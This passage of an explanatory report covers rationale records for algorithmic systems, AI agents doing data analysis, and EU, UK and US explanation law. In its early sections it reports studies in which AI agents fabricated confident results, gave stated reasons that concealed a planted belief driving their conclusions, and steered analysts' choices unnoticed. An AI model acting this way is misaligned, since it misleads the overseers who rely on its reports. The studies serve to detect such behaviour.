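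Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. A city should at least keep its prompts. The instructions "find out whether the street code helps" and "show that the street code helps" could lead to different models, and without the prompt, nobody could tell which instruction the data scientist had given.

A form with fixed boxes is unlikely to capture everything an agent decides. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work fell outside their list of categories. In one example, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

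### Logs, stated reasons and reconstructions

An AI can contribute three things to a rationale record, and they are easy to confuse. The table shows what each might look like for the missing floor areas.

| | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log | "Read 5,000 rows. Floor area missing in 200. Filled with mean, 85." | What the agent did, including attempts it abandoned | Why it did so, and what it never tried |
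| A reason given at the time | "Only 4% of the values are missing, so the average is adequate." | A claim that people can check | Whether this is what led to the choice |
| A reason reconstructed later | "The gaps were probably filled to avoid losing reports, according to a comment in the code." | What someone wrote down at the time | Anything that nobody wrote down |

The log should come from the software that runs the agent, because an agent's own summary may be wrong. In trial runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely made-up results. The auditor could catch this because it had the full transcript of each session.

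Reconstruction is mainly useful for older systems. Programmers usually attach a short message to each *commit*, or saved change to the code, and these messages sometimes include reasons. *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) studied messages about the part of Linux that shuts programs down when a computer runs out of memory. Software that looks for grammatical signs of cause, purpose or manner found at most 41% of the 774 sentences that people had marked as containing both a decision and a reason. It missed, for instance, a sentence about removing a function "which will make the code easier to read". Dhaouadi and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT to pick out the decision and the reason in each sentence. Linux is a favourable case because the project explicitly asks its programmers to explain their changes.

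Commit messages often omit the reason for a change. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) traced the reasons for 63 commits in five widely used Java projects. The message for one commit recorded only that the programmers were dropping support for a network protocol. The reason, an Android bug that crashed programs, was in a separate discussion, along with the workarounds people had considered. Across the sample, commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. Bug reports and the discussions where programmers propose changes more often gave the need for it and the rejected alternatives, which an affected person would most want to know.

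Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool that uses a language model to collect and summarise such sentences. On 50 commits not used to develop it, its recall was 93.2% and its precision 51.4%. If 100 sentences in the files state a goal, a need or an alternative, Argus picks out about 181 sentences, of which 93 are right. This is reasonable for someone who will read the results, because discarding a wrong sentence is easier than searching for a missing one. Evaluators rated the summaries as accurate, but they compared them with reference summaries. These results show that Argus reports fairly well what people wrote, which may not be why they acted. If an agent wrote the commit message, Argus can recover only the reason the agent stated.

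### Does a stated reason show why the model acted?

Researchers call a model's stated reason *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. An experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, shows why faithfulness is hard to judge from the text alone. They gave agents opposite beliefs about four scientific questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, with 20 agents for each belief, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models, wrote down its reason for each, and chose one to report.

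The conclusions tended to follow the beliefs. Those on immigration did so even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and people's attitudes. Yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts who read a sample of 40 approved 31 of them.

The written reasons also looked respectable. Two agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same result from a simple model, a slight negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and switched to a model that would remove them. A competent statistician might have written either comment, and neither agent mentioned its belief, which was the only thing the researchers had varied. Both comments may still be true, and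 the second agent may have switched models because of the differences between countries, with its belief making that objection more salient. But someone who read only its stated reason would have missed an important part of the cause.

When researchers at Anthropic study why an AI model misbehaved, they treat its written reasoning cautiously, since it may not reflect the model's actual reasons, and also check how the behaviour changes in similar runs. The city could do the same by running the agent 20 times on the original files and 20 times on a copy with 40% of the floor areas missing. If the agent used the average just as often, the small number of gaps probably wasn't why it chose that method. In Miao and colleagues' study a run cost about $1.68, so 40 runs would cost less than $70. A decision made by people in a meeting can't be rerun in this way. However, the test needs the same version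 of the model, and it measures a general tendency, so it can't prove what happened in the original run.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that stated reasons are useful even if they don't reflect how a decision was actually made. They take accountability to mean explaining one's conduct to people who can question and judge it. Those people judge the explanation they get because they can't observe the internal process behind the conduct. The researchers propose treating an AI system as a stand-in for an accountable actor, without claiming that it is morally responsible. They trained three models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, or on reversed versions of those rules. The models trained on the reversed rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest instead of safety. So even a reason made up after a decision can carry information about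 a model's training.

However, that information concerns a pattern over many answers and doesn't settle why the agent used the average for houseboats. Accountability also usually involves a possible sanction, as Binns pointed out, and the city can't sanction an agent. The argument does work for justification, as distinct from explanation. Anyone can test the proposed justification that "only 4% are missing". If an inspector finds that 180 of the 200 reports concern houseboats, the 4% figure is still correct but the reason is a bad one, whether or not it influenced the agent's choice.

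### What a human reviewer has to add

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin give grounds for doubting that having a person read and sign the agent's reason is a sufficient safeguard. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of a coding agent. The task involved four analytical choices with two defensible options each, such as measuring the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would argue for.

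The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A record written and signed by these analysts would therefore have looked like human reasoning.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in itself. The trial was small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, points out that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. It's also unclear whether people should work without agents. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the same trial, says that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it.

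The reviewer can protect her judgment by writing down what she would choose, and why, before she reads the agent's proposal. She should then check what the code does. Zhang and Coston's checklist covers which columns the code uses for the outcome, the past decision and the other facts, which records it trains on, how it weights them, and how it produces its predictions. They have not yet tested the checklist in practice, but a reviewer using it would catch code that doesn't match its description.

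She also has to supply knowledge that isn't in the files, such as how inspectors chose which homes to visit. Finally, she should try at least one alternative. Turner (2026) sets a sensible standard for signing an analysis in *AI advice and expert judgment*, a data scientist's comment on the trial. The person signing should be able to explain why the choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change with different choices.

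For the missing floor areas, the finished entry might read:

> The agent filled in 200 missing floor areas with the average, giving as its reason that only 4% were missing. None of us had considered how to handle missing areas. On 2 June I asked the inspectors, who told me that a blank usually means a houseboat. This was true of 180 of the 200. We tried a separate category for houseboats, which changed 6 of the 200 inspections. We have used it since 9 June, because we can't estimate the size of a houseboat from the average size of a flat. E. Visser, head of enforcement.

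The last reason is the city's own, because Visser can defend it and has the authority to change it. If nobody has time to review a minor setting, the entry should be "chosen by the agent, not reviewed".

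## What the law requires to be recorded and disclosed

Organisations can't always choose what goes in their rationale records or who reads them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some organisations to record the reasons for their design choices, and the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. But the recorded reasons go to regulators, and the explanation that people receive doesn't have to include them.

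Suppose a bank chooses to count missed payments from the last five years, not two, and writes down its reason. It then refuses a borrower because of a default four years ago, which a two-year window would have ignored. Does she have a right to know why the bank chose five years?

These laws fit the credit applicant's case better than the holiday-let owner's. Credit scoring is in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, along with uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. A model for inspecting holiday lets probably isn't on the list, because illegal letting is usually an administrative offence rather than a crime. An inspector's visit also may not affect the owner seriously enough for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to apply. The owner may have a better claim under national administrative law, where courts have their own rules about reasons that an authority gives after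 making a decision.

### The technical file

The AI Act requires the *provider*, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or puts its name on it, to record the reasons for its design choices. The provider must write a technical file before anyone uses the system, keep it up to date, and preserve it for ten years. Annex IV lists what the file must contain, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimises for, and why the provider's performance measures suit the system.

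The five-year window belongs in the file if it is a "key" choice, but the annex doesn't define "key". The annex also requires less information than was in the full record of the street code. It doesn't mention rejected alternatives or the person who made the choice, although test reports must be dated and signed. The only trade-offs it lists are those made in meeting the Act's technical requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. If the bank chose a data source because it was cheap, the file might not include that reason. For the data, the annex mostly requires a description of where it came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it.

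A bank could therefore write "we use five years of payment history because it improves performance" and argue that this is a rationale. An authority could reply that the file must be clear and comprehensive enough to show whether the system complies with the Act. Until such cases are decided, nobody can be sure how much detail is enough.

The annex requires the provider to describe relevant changes during the system's life, but not to keep reasons it has since replaced. A bank that wants to show why it originally chose five years still needs a series of dated records.

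The Act's rules on data deal more closely with the choices that affected people might dispute. *Article 10* requires a provider's data practices to cover "the relevant design choices" and the provider's assumptions about what the data measure. The bank, for example, has repayment records only for people it lent to. If it uses those records to predict how all applicants would behave, it assumes that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones. Article 10 requires the bank to formulate that assumption.

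Providers must also look for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, as they could on Canal Street. Article 10 requires providers to examine and deal with such problems, but it does not require them to tell the people affected.

### Who may read the file

The file is for national authorities and *notified bodies*, the independent organisations that governments authorise to check products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, did not change who the file is for. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently need a check by a notified body. A bank therefore assesses its own credit model, and people outside the bank may never read why it chose five years unless an authority asks for the file.

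The borrower has no right to see the documentation herself, but public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain it if they need it for their work. They get it through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, and can ask for it in accessible language. If the borrower suspects that the five-year window disadvantages women returning from maternity leave, she could complain to such a body, which could read and test the bank's reason for the window.

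The same amendment lets "small mid-caps" give the required information in a simplified form, as small and medium-sized firms already could. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes small mid-caps as firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million. The European Commission has to design the form, and its design will largely determine whether firms give their reasons or only tick a box.

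A provider may decide that its system poses too little risk to count as high-risk, even though it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III. The amendment also removed the requirement for such a provider to publish a short summary of its reasons. The provider must still enter the system in a public EU database. It keeps its full assessment on file, and authorities can ask for it.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

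*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives the borrower her own right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. If she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a loan officer had the final say.

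The default four years ago was a main element of this decision. Arguably the five-year rule was one too, because the default would not have counted without it. It is harder to call the reason for the rule a main element. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A lawyer could use this argument to ask for the reason, but the article doesn't mention design.

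Article 86 binds the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, but the duty to write down reasons falls on the provider. If the bank bought its model from a software company, the bank must give the explanation even though the company has the file, and the bank's staff may never have seen the reason for the five years. A bank that intends to answer such questions should ask for the reasons in its purchase contract.

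Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. The GDPR provides it for some decisions, and the Digital Services Act has separate rules on the reasons that online platforms give their users.

### What applies now

The duties on the technical file and on data do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III. Shortly before that date, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

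The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its model in November 2027 and doesn't change it significantly may never have to write the file. For lenders, much will depend on whether retraining a model every year counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

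It is less clear whether the borrower can already use Article 86. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the article, and most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't mention the article. The exemption for existing systems seems to support the later date, since every system in use today went into use before December 2027. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a borrower in the EU.

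### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on the GDPR's right to an explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", the phrase in Article 15 of the GDPR. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. In 2019 the court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The agency gave her nothing more, yet the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing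 the ruling, decided that the agency had complied.

CK sued again, and the new court appointed an expert. He thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. He thought it should also list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had reason to want a check, because the information the agency had sent CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of what it had told the phone company.

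The Austrian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the GDPR requires. In February 2025 the Court of Justice answered that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. She must be able to tell which of her data the agency used, and the agency can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

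An organisation that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception.

### Whether the ruling covers design choices

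The ruling probably requires the bank to tell the borrower about the five-year window, since that is a principle it applied to her data. The bank could also reveal the window through a counterfactual: "If your default had been more than five years ago, we would have approved the loan." It could do both without explaining why it chose five years instead of two.

The judgment comes closest to requiring reasons where it repeats official guidelines on automated decisions, under which an organisation should find simple ways to tell people about "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching" the decision. This means the rationale for the decision, not for the system's design, and the word "or" suggests that the criteria alone could be enough. The Austrian court had also asked specifically whether CK should get information on where the agency's parameters and input variables came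 from. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in general terms and did not adopt that item.

Still, a lawyer could find some support in the judgment for a broader reading. The court held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision effectively. If the borrower accepts every fact in her file and objects only to the window, she needs the bank's reason for it. The court's own suggestion, a counterfactual, also serves that purpose poorly if Freiesleben and colleagues are right that counterfactuals rarely show that a particular decision was wrong.

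*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guidelines' recommendations for good practice also include telling people why an organisation considers certain categories of data and why a profile is relevant to the decision. The first of these is a reason for a design choice. It would cover why the bank uses payment history, and perhaps why it goes back five years. But it is a recommendation, and the court did not make it a duty.

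In practice, the bank may have to give its reason anyway. People who face a fully automated decision can usually ask for human review and contest the result. If the borrower argues that a four-year-old default has little bearing on her creditworthiness now, the reviewer can hardly answer her without explaining why the bank disagrees.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

State and colleagues asked experts in AI and law to judge the kinds of explanation that computer scientists produce. They used a fictional case in which a bank's automated system rejects a loan application, and presented explanations made with SHAP and with contrastive methods, which show similar cases that had a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six interviews.

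The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged whether an explanation was lawful largely by how well it allowed people to exercise their rights, which is close to the test the court later used. They also suggested that the bank and the applicant may want different things from an explanation. The study had too few participants to establish what lawyers in general think, but it suggests that a bank shouldn't assume a SHAP chart is enough. The experts saw only outcome explanations, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred reasons for the design.

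*Two Means to an End Goal* reports interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation, who discussed a system that France's family benefits agency uses to look for fraud. The system covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The experts distinguished descriptive from normative explainability, and individual from collective challenges to decisions. They warned that neither explanations nor appeals help much if the policy behind the system is flawed.

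The rights in the GDPR and in Article 86 mostly suit individual challenges. If the French agency had chosen a poor target, up to 100,000 households a year would each have to ask about their own case, and none would have a clear right to know why the agency chose it. An organisation acting for all of them could make better use of the technical file, but it has no power to demand it.

### The United Kingdom

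Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. British courts may take the ruling on Dun & Bradstreet into account, but they don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more situations than before, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards don't require organisations to give reasons for the system's design.

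The ICO's non-binding guidance, on which Leslie and Briggs based their workbook, comes closer to calling for a recorded design rationale, because it asks organisations to record the alternatives they rejected. But after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, the ICO put the guidance under review and warned that it might change.

Public bodies also have the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing records of the algorithmic tools they use. It has fields for a tool's purpose and expected benefits, the process it replaced, and the alternatives the organisation considered. Government policy requires central departments to publish these records, with some exceptions, but local councils can choose whether to do so.

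Anyone can read such a record, unlike the AI Act's technical file. But the field for alternatives is about the tool as a whole. A council could fill it in by writing that it had considered sorting reports by hand, much as The Hague did in the Dutch register, without explaining why it used the street code. A council could also give that reason, and this field would be a natural place for it.

### Credit refusals in the United States

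Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

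These are reasons for the refusal, such as "delinquent credit obligations". Under the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The borrower would learn even less than under the European ruling, because the lender could mention her late payments in the notice without revealing the five-year window.

The commentary also accepts different ways of finding the principal reasons. A lender that adds up points can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and look for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average. Suppose the figures are these:

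| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 20 | 22 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she is 10 points short on her job and 4 on her payments, so the main reason is her job. The main reason becomes her payments if the lender compares her with all applicants, because she is then 12 points short on her job and 20 on her payments. Choosing the comparison is a design choice about the explanation itself, like choosing the baseline in SHAP, and the notice doesn't have to state which comparison the lender used.

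The lender must keep the application, the information it used and its statement of reasons, generally for 25 months. The rule on notices doesn't require the lender to keep records explaining the design of its scoring system, such as the engineer's records in the lawsuit Selbst and Barocas imagined.

The table compares the duties as they stood in December 2026.

| Duty | What the organisation must record | Who may see it | Must it give a reason for the design choice? |
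|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV (from December 2027 for Annex III uses) | A technical file, including key design choices | Authorities and notified bodies, and rights bodies on request | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 10 (same date) | Data practices, for the technical file | The same | Not expressly, but it must formulate its assumptions |
| AI Act, Article 86 (starting date unclear) | No separate record | The affected person, who gets an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | No |
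| GDPR, Article 15 | No separate record | The affected person, who gets the procedure and principles applied; an authority or court sees claimed trade secrets first | No, though guidelines recommend it for categories of data |
| UK transparency record | Purpose, benefits, previous process and alternatives | Everyone | Only for using the tool at all |
| US Regulation B | The application, the information used and the reasons for refusal | The applicant sees the reasons, and regulators can inspect the rest | No |

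## Turning records into an explanation for the affected person

The city's record of why it uses the street code contains the answer to the owner's question, but nobody wrote it for her. It has ten parts, three options and two sets of test results. The laws on explanation probably don't require the city to send her any of it. If the city wants to answer her anyway, it has to turn the record into a few sentences she can understand and act on.

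### From the record to the letter

The city first has to decide what she may challenge, since explaining a choice that nobody will reconsider has little point. She could dispute the facts in her file, the way the city applied its rule to her, or the rule itself. *Conceptualising Contestability* analyses submissions to an Australian government discussion paper on AI ethics. The submissions mostly treated contestability as a protection for individuals and emphasised human review. A city that took this view might hear only complaints about the facts or how the rule was applied. The invented city also accepts objections to its choice of the street code, because that choice decided her case and the record already lists conditions for reopening it. It doesn't accept objections to the limit on holiday letting, which is a matter for the council.

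Next, someone has to select the choices that affected her result. One way is to start from the design the city used and change one choice at a time. In the table of 24 designs, she would still have had a visit if the city had predicted nights over the limit or trained on two years of cases. She would not have had one if the city had left out the street or paid for only 100 inspections. Her letter therefore needs passages on the street and the number of inspections. The table didn't cover the use of anonymous reports, so the city should test that choice too before it tells her that the letter covers every choice that affected her result.

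The explanation can leave choices that made no difference to her for a fuller account, even if they matter greatly to the city. Huang and Grote point out that the information that justifies using a model on a population may be very different from what one person needs to contest a decision about her.

For each design choice it covers, the letter to the affected person should give the reason in plain words, the main alternatives, and how the choice disadvantages people like her. She needs the alternatives to know what to ask for instead.

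The letter also needs to say how to challenge the decision, which is easy to lose when people copy text from one document to another. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) gives an example from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform that removes a user's post must send the user a statement of reasons and submit a version to a public database. The database's form has 35 fields, which cover the rule, the facts and whether the decision was automated, but none is for how to challenge the decision. The law requires that information only in the statement to the user. If the city pasted an entry from its public register into the owner's letter, she might learn the reason but not whom to write to.

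Suppose that the letter arrives after the inspector's visit, because a warning would give an illegal landlord time to move the guests out, but before the city closes her file. Suppose also that hers is one of the ten streets that the city has investigated most. The passage on the street might read as follows, in 120 words:

> We chose your home partly because of your street. Without the street, we would not have visited you. We use it because it found the most illegal lets in a test of 200 visits. Using the street found 140, using only your district found 136, and using neither found 128. But using the street also led to more needless visits on ten streets, including yours. Some tenants say these streets stand out only because we keep going back. We cannot tell from our test whether they are right. You have until 30 June to write to Noor Bakker to correct your file or object to our use of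 your street. She did not choose this rule, and she can ask the council to change it. She will reply within four weeks.

The owner can now propose the district instead, or take up the tenants' argument. She also knows that her objection will go to someone other than the head of enforcement, who made the choice.

The passage leaves out a lot from the record, including a lawyer's point that a street also reflects who lives there and an admission that nobody had checked which groups get more visits. An owner who suspects discrimination needs to know this more than the figure of 136. If the letter has room for only one objection, there is a good case for using the lawyer's instead of the tenants'.

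The rest can go into two more layers. The second layer, a two-page note that the letter links to and the city mails on request, could begin with the lawyer's objection. It would then give the number of needless visits under each option, the council's instruction to put finding violations first, and the other design choices. It could also correct a simplification in the letter by explaining that the "visits" in the test were past investigations. The third layer would hold the dated record and the test results, without anyone's personal data.

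Few owners will open the third layer, but their advisers might. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* reports interviews with 44 people involved in housing assistance in the United States and India, including lawyers, social workers and staff of non-governmental organisations, who connected applicants with public services. The interviews suggest that applicants need to know why they were refused, but that this alone is not enough to help them contest the decision. An adviser with letters from thirty owners on the same street could use the full record to challenge the rule for all of them, which no single owner is likely to attempt.

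### An assurance from Amsterdam

The owner's letter can be compared with an information sheet about Amsterdam's system for ranking reports of illegal holiday lets. Yurrita and colleagues wrote the sheet for their interviews, summarising the city's 2020 register entry. Under potential harms, the sheet read, "Good-quality data has been used, ensuring that it does not contain biases."

That may have been true, but an owner has no basis for disagreeing with it, because she doesn't know what made the data good, which biases anyone looked for, or what other data the city could have used. The sentence also fails the test of swapping the chosen option for a rejected one, because it would fit any dataset equally well. The invented city could instead write two sentences that an owner could dispute: "We used records of past investigations because we have no others. Inspectors went to some streets more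 often, so the records may overstate the problem there."

The researchers wrote the wording on the sheet themselves. The current entry in the Algorithm Register doesn't contain that assurance, but it has a similar one. Amsterdam wrote that it had taken several measures to make sure the risk estimates were not based on chance. It named one, a continuous evaluation during the pilot, but gave no results.

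A second Amsterdam entry in the Algorithm Register, *Enforcement of Illegal Subletting*, describes a model for finding tenants who sublet social housing. The city tested the model but never put it into use. According to the entry, experts had "carefully compiled" the model's indicators and checked them for bias and discrimination, but the entry doesn't list them. The "Considerations" field, which is empty in the holiday-let entry, only repeats how supervisors would use the model.

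These entries fall short of the register's purpose. According to NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, people must be able to understand how algorithms contribute to decisions about them, because otherwise they can't effectively challenge a wrong decision. The register does show that the system exists and which data it uses, which is enough for a journalist or councillor to start asking questions.

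### Reasons to keep something back

The city might worry that people will *game* the system by making changes that lower their score without obeying the rules. The risk depends on which input the explanation reveals. An owner can't easily move her home to another street or make her neighbour sign a report. But if the model searched online adverts for certain phrases, publishing the phrases would teach illegal landlords to avoid them. The city could still disclose that it searches adverts, and why, while keeping the phrases secret, because the reason for an input usually reveals less than the exact rule.

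A company that sold the city its model might object that the reasons are trade secrets. The city's contract could let an outside body decide how much the owner may see, similar to the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Most of the reasons in the street-code record would be of little use to a competitor because they concern the council's priorities and a test on the city's own cases.

The most convincing reason for leaving things out of the letter is that too much information would overload the reader. Almost everyone Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted to spend as little effort as possible understanding the city's information, and one asked for all the detail to come at the end. Presenting the information in layers solves most of this problem, so overload is not a good reason to withhold something altogether.

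Staff may also write less candidly if they expect the public to read their records. An explanation like "We included the street because it was in the file" is useful, but staff are unlikely to write it if they know it will appear in a newspaper. It might help to delay publishing the records, or to promise staff that an honest "not considered" won't count against them.

However, the organisation decides what to withhold, and it has an interest in withholding whatever is most embarrassing. A reasonable compromise is to mark every omission. If the city states in the two-page note that it has withheld one reason, on what ground, and who approved this, an adviser can at least ask a court or an ombudsman to look at the omission.

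### Justifications for Austrian jobseekers

Kolarova and Schmude approach the writing from the side of justification. They argue that people treat a decision-making system as though it had intentions, namely those of the institution behind it. People therefore want to know why a decision is right as well as how the system produced it. They propose that a justification should be:

- *normative*, describing the values and aims behind the system, where a technical account would describe its features
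- *argumentative*, including the views of different people with a stake in it
- *challengeable*, presented in a way that invites opposition
- *relational*, suited to the relationship between the institution and the person reading

The owner's letter does fairly well on the last three. It includes the tenants' view, states what the test can't settle, and is written for a resident rather than a programmer. It is weaker on the first because it never explains why finding a few more violations is worth sending inspectors to more innocent people. The record doesn't include the council's reason for that priority either, so the city would have to ask the council.

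Kolarova and Schmude illustrate the principles with two designs for a system that Austria's public employment agency, the AMS, had planned to use. The system would have rated how employable jobseekers were, to help counsellors decide what support to offer them. Its introduction came to a halt in 2020.

The first design covers whether a wrong classification could harm people, and gives information on both sides. The second lists the institution's own ethical principles as the ones that guided the system's development. Both are meant to help jobseekers think about whether to contest a decision or contact a supervisor, rather than to give a single correct answer.

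The first design seems more useful. A jobseeker who learns how a wrong rating might harm her can check whether this has happened to her. A list of principles from the institution could easily become another assurance like Amsterdam's. Kolarova and Schmude partly address this by suggesting a second sheet on whether the system meets the principles in practice. Theirs is a position paper, and it includes no test of either design with jobseekers.

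Kolarova and Schmude also expect justifications to make unfavourable decisions easier to accept, provided the person shares the institution's aims. This gives institutions a motive to write justifications and to make them flattering. Kolarova and Schmude acknowledge that someone could tune a justification to satisfy its readers while the system discriminates, so they want factual explanations alongside it. They also say institutions should remain responsible for checking their own decisions. Otherwise the result might resemble cookie notices, which gave people so many decisions that many stopped paying attention.

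### What developers write

The data scientist knows the system best, but an experiment on developers suggests that she shouldn't write the letter alone. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) gave 194 graduate students a working model for an imaginary medical device. Most of the students had some experience in data science or software engineering. The device would photograph a person's eye and rate the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 to 4. The students had to write a general account of the device and an explanation of one patient's result. The task took about eight hours.

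In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. The policy was either a single sentence calling for clear, plain-language documentation, or that sentence followed by a detailed list of requirements. Its stated purpose was either to preserve people's dignity or to help people work effectively with AI, though some versions had no stated purpose. The students had to assess their own compliance, which didn't affect their grades. In the second experiment, 70 students all received the detailed list. The researchers graded them on compliance and told them to write the general account for nurses and the individual explanation for patients.

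The wording of the policy made hardly any difference. In the first experiment, 98% of the individual explanations included a picture of the eye with some areas highlighted, often with no guidance on how to read it. One student printed a row of raw numbers showing how much each pixel had contributed. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations would mean little to anyone without training in machine learning, and that 66% ignored how people would use the device. Few of the explanations written for patients covered what the result meant for them or what to do next.

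Grading raised compliance with most of the requirements, but only 20% of the graded students reported which personal data the system had used, and only 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The graded explanations took somewhat more account of how people would use the device, but they were no easier to understand. Enforcement can apparently get developers to add missing items, such as a route for complaints, more easily than it can get them to write explanations that other people can understand.

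The detailed policy required language that an American eighth-grader, aged about 13 or 14, could read. Nahar and colleagues measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Only four of the explanations for patients passed, and no student passed on both documents. The passage in the owner's letter averages 12 words per sentence and about 1.43 syllables per word, which gives a grade level of about 6. But the formula measures only the length of sentences and words, so a passage can pass without making sense.

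A few students did write well. One named the disease, explained in one sentence what it does to the eye, and told the patient to see a specialist urgently. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that the task is possible, and they recommend training developers, having them interview the people they write for, and testing drafts on those people.

One limit of the study is that the researchers graded the explanations themselves instead of asking patients or nurses to do it. The students were also doing coursework without access to a clinic, whereas a city's data scientist can talk to the people who answer the phones. And the students mostly explained what a model does. Reasons for design choices may be easier to put into plain words, since "we wanted to find more violations" needs no statistics, but the study didn't test that.

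### What software can fill in

Much of the owner's letter is the same for everyone on her street, so the city doesn't need to write each letter by hand. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, generate explanations from a decision's *provenance*, a record of the data, people, organisations and steps that led to it.

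A lawyer or other expert first writes a model sentence, such as "Your credit score was impacted by a late payment". An engineer marks the parts that vary from person to person and makes sure the system logs them. For each decision, the software traces back through the log to find these details, and a grammar program puts them into the sentence. The program can also produce a version for staff, with "the borrower's credit score" instead of "your credit score". Each detail can link to the underlying record, which would suit a layered letter.

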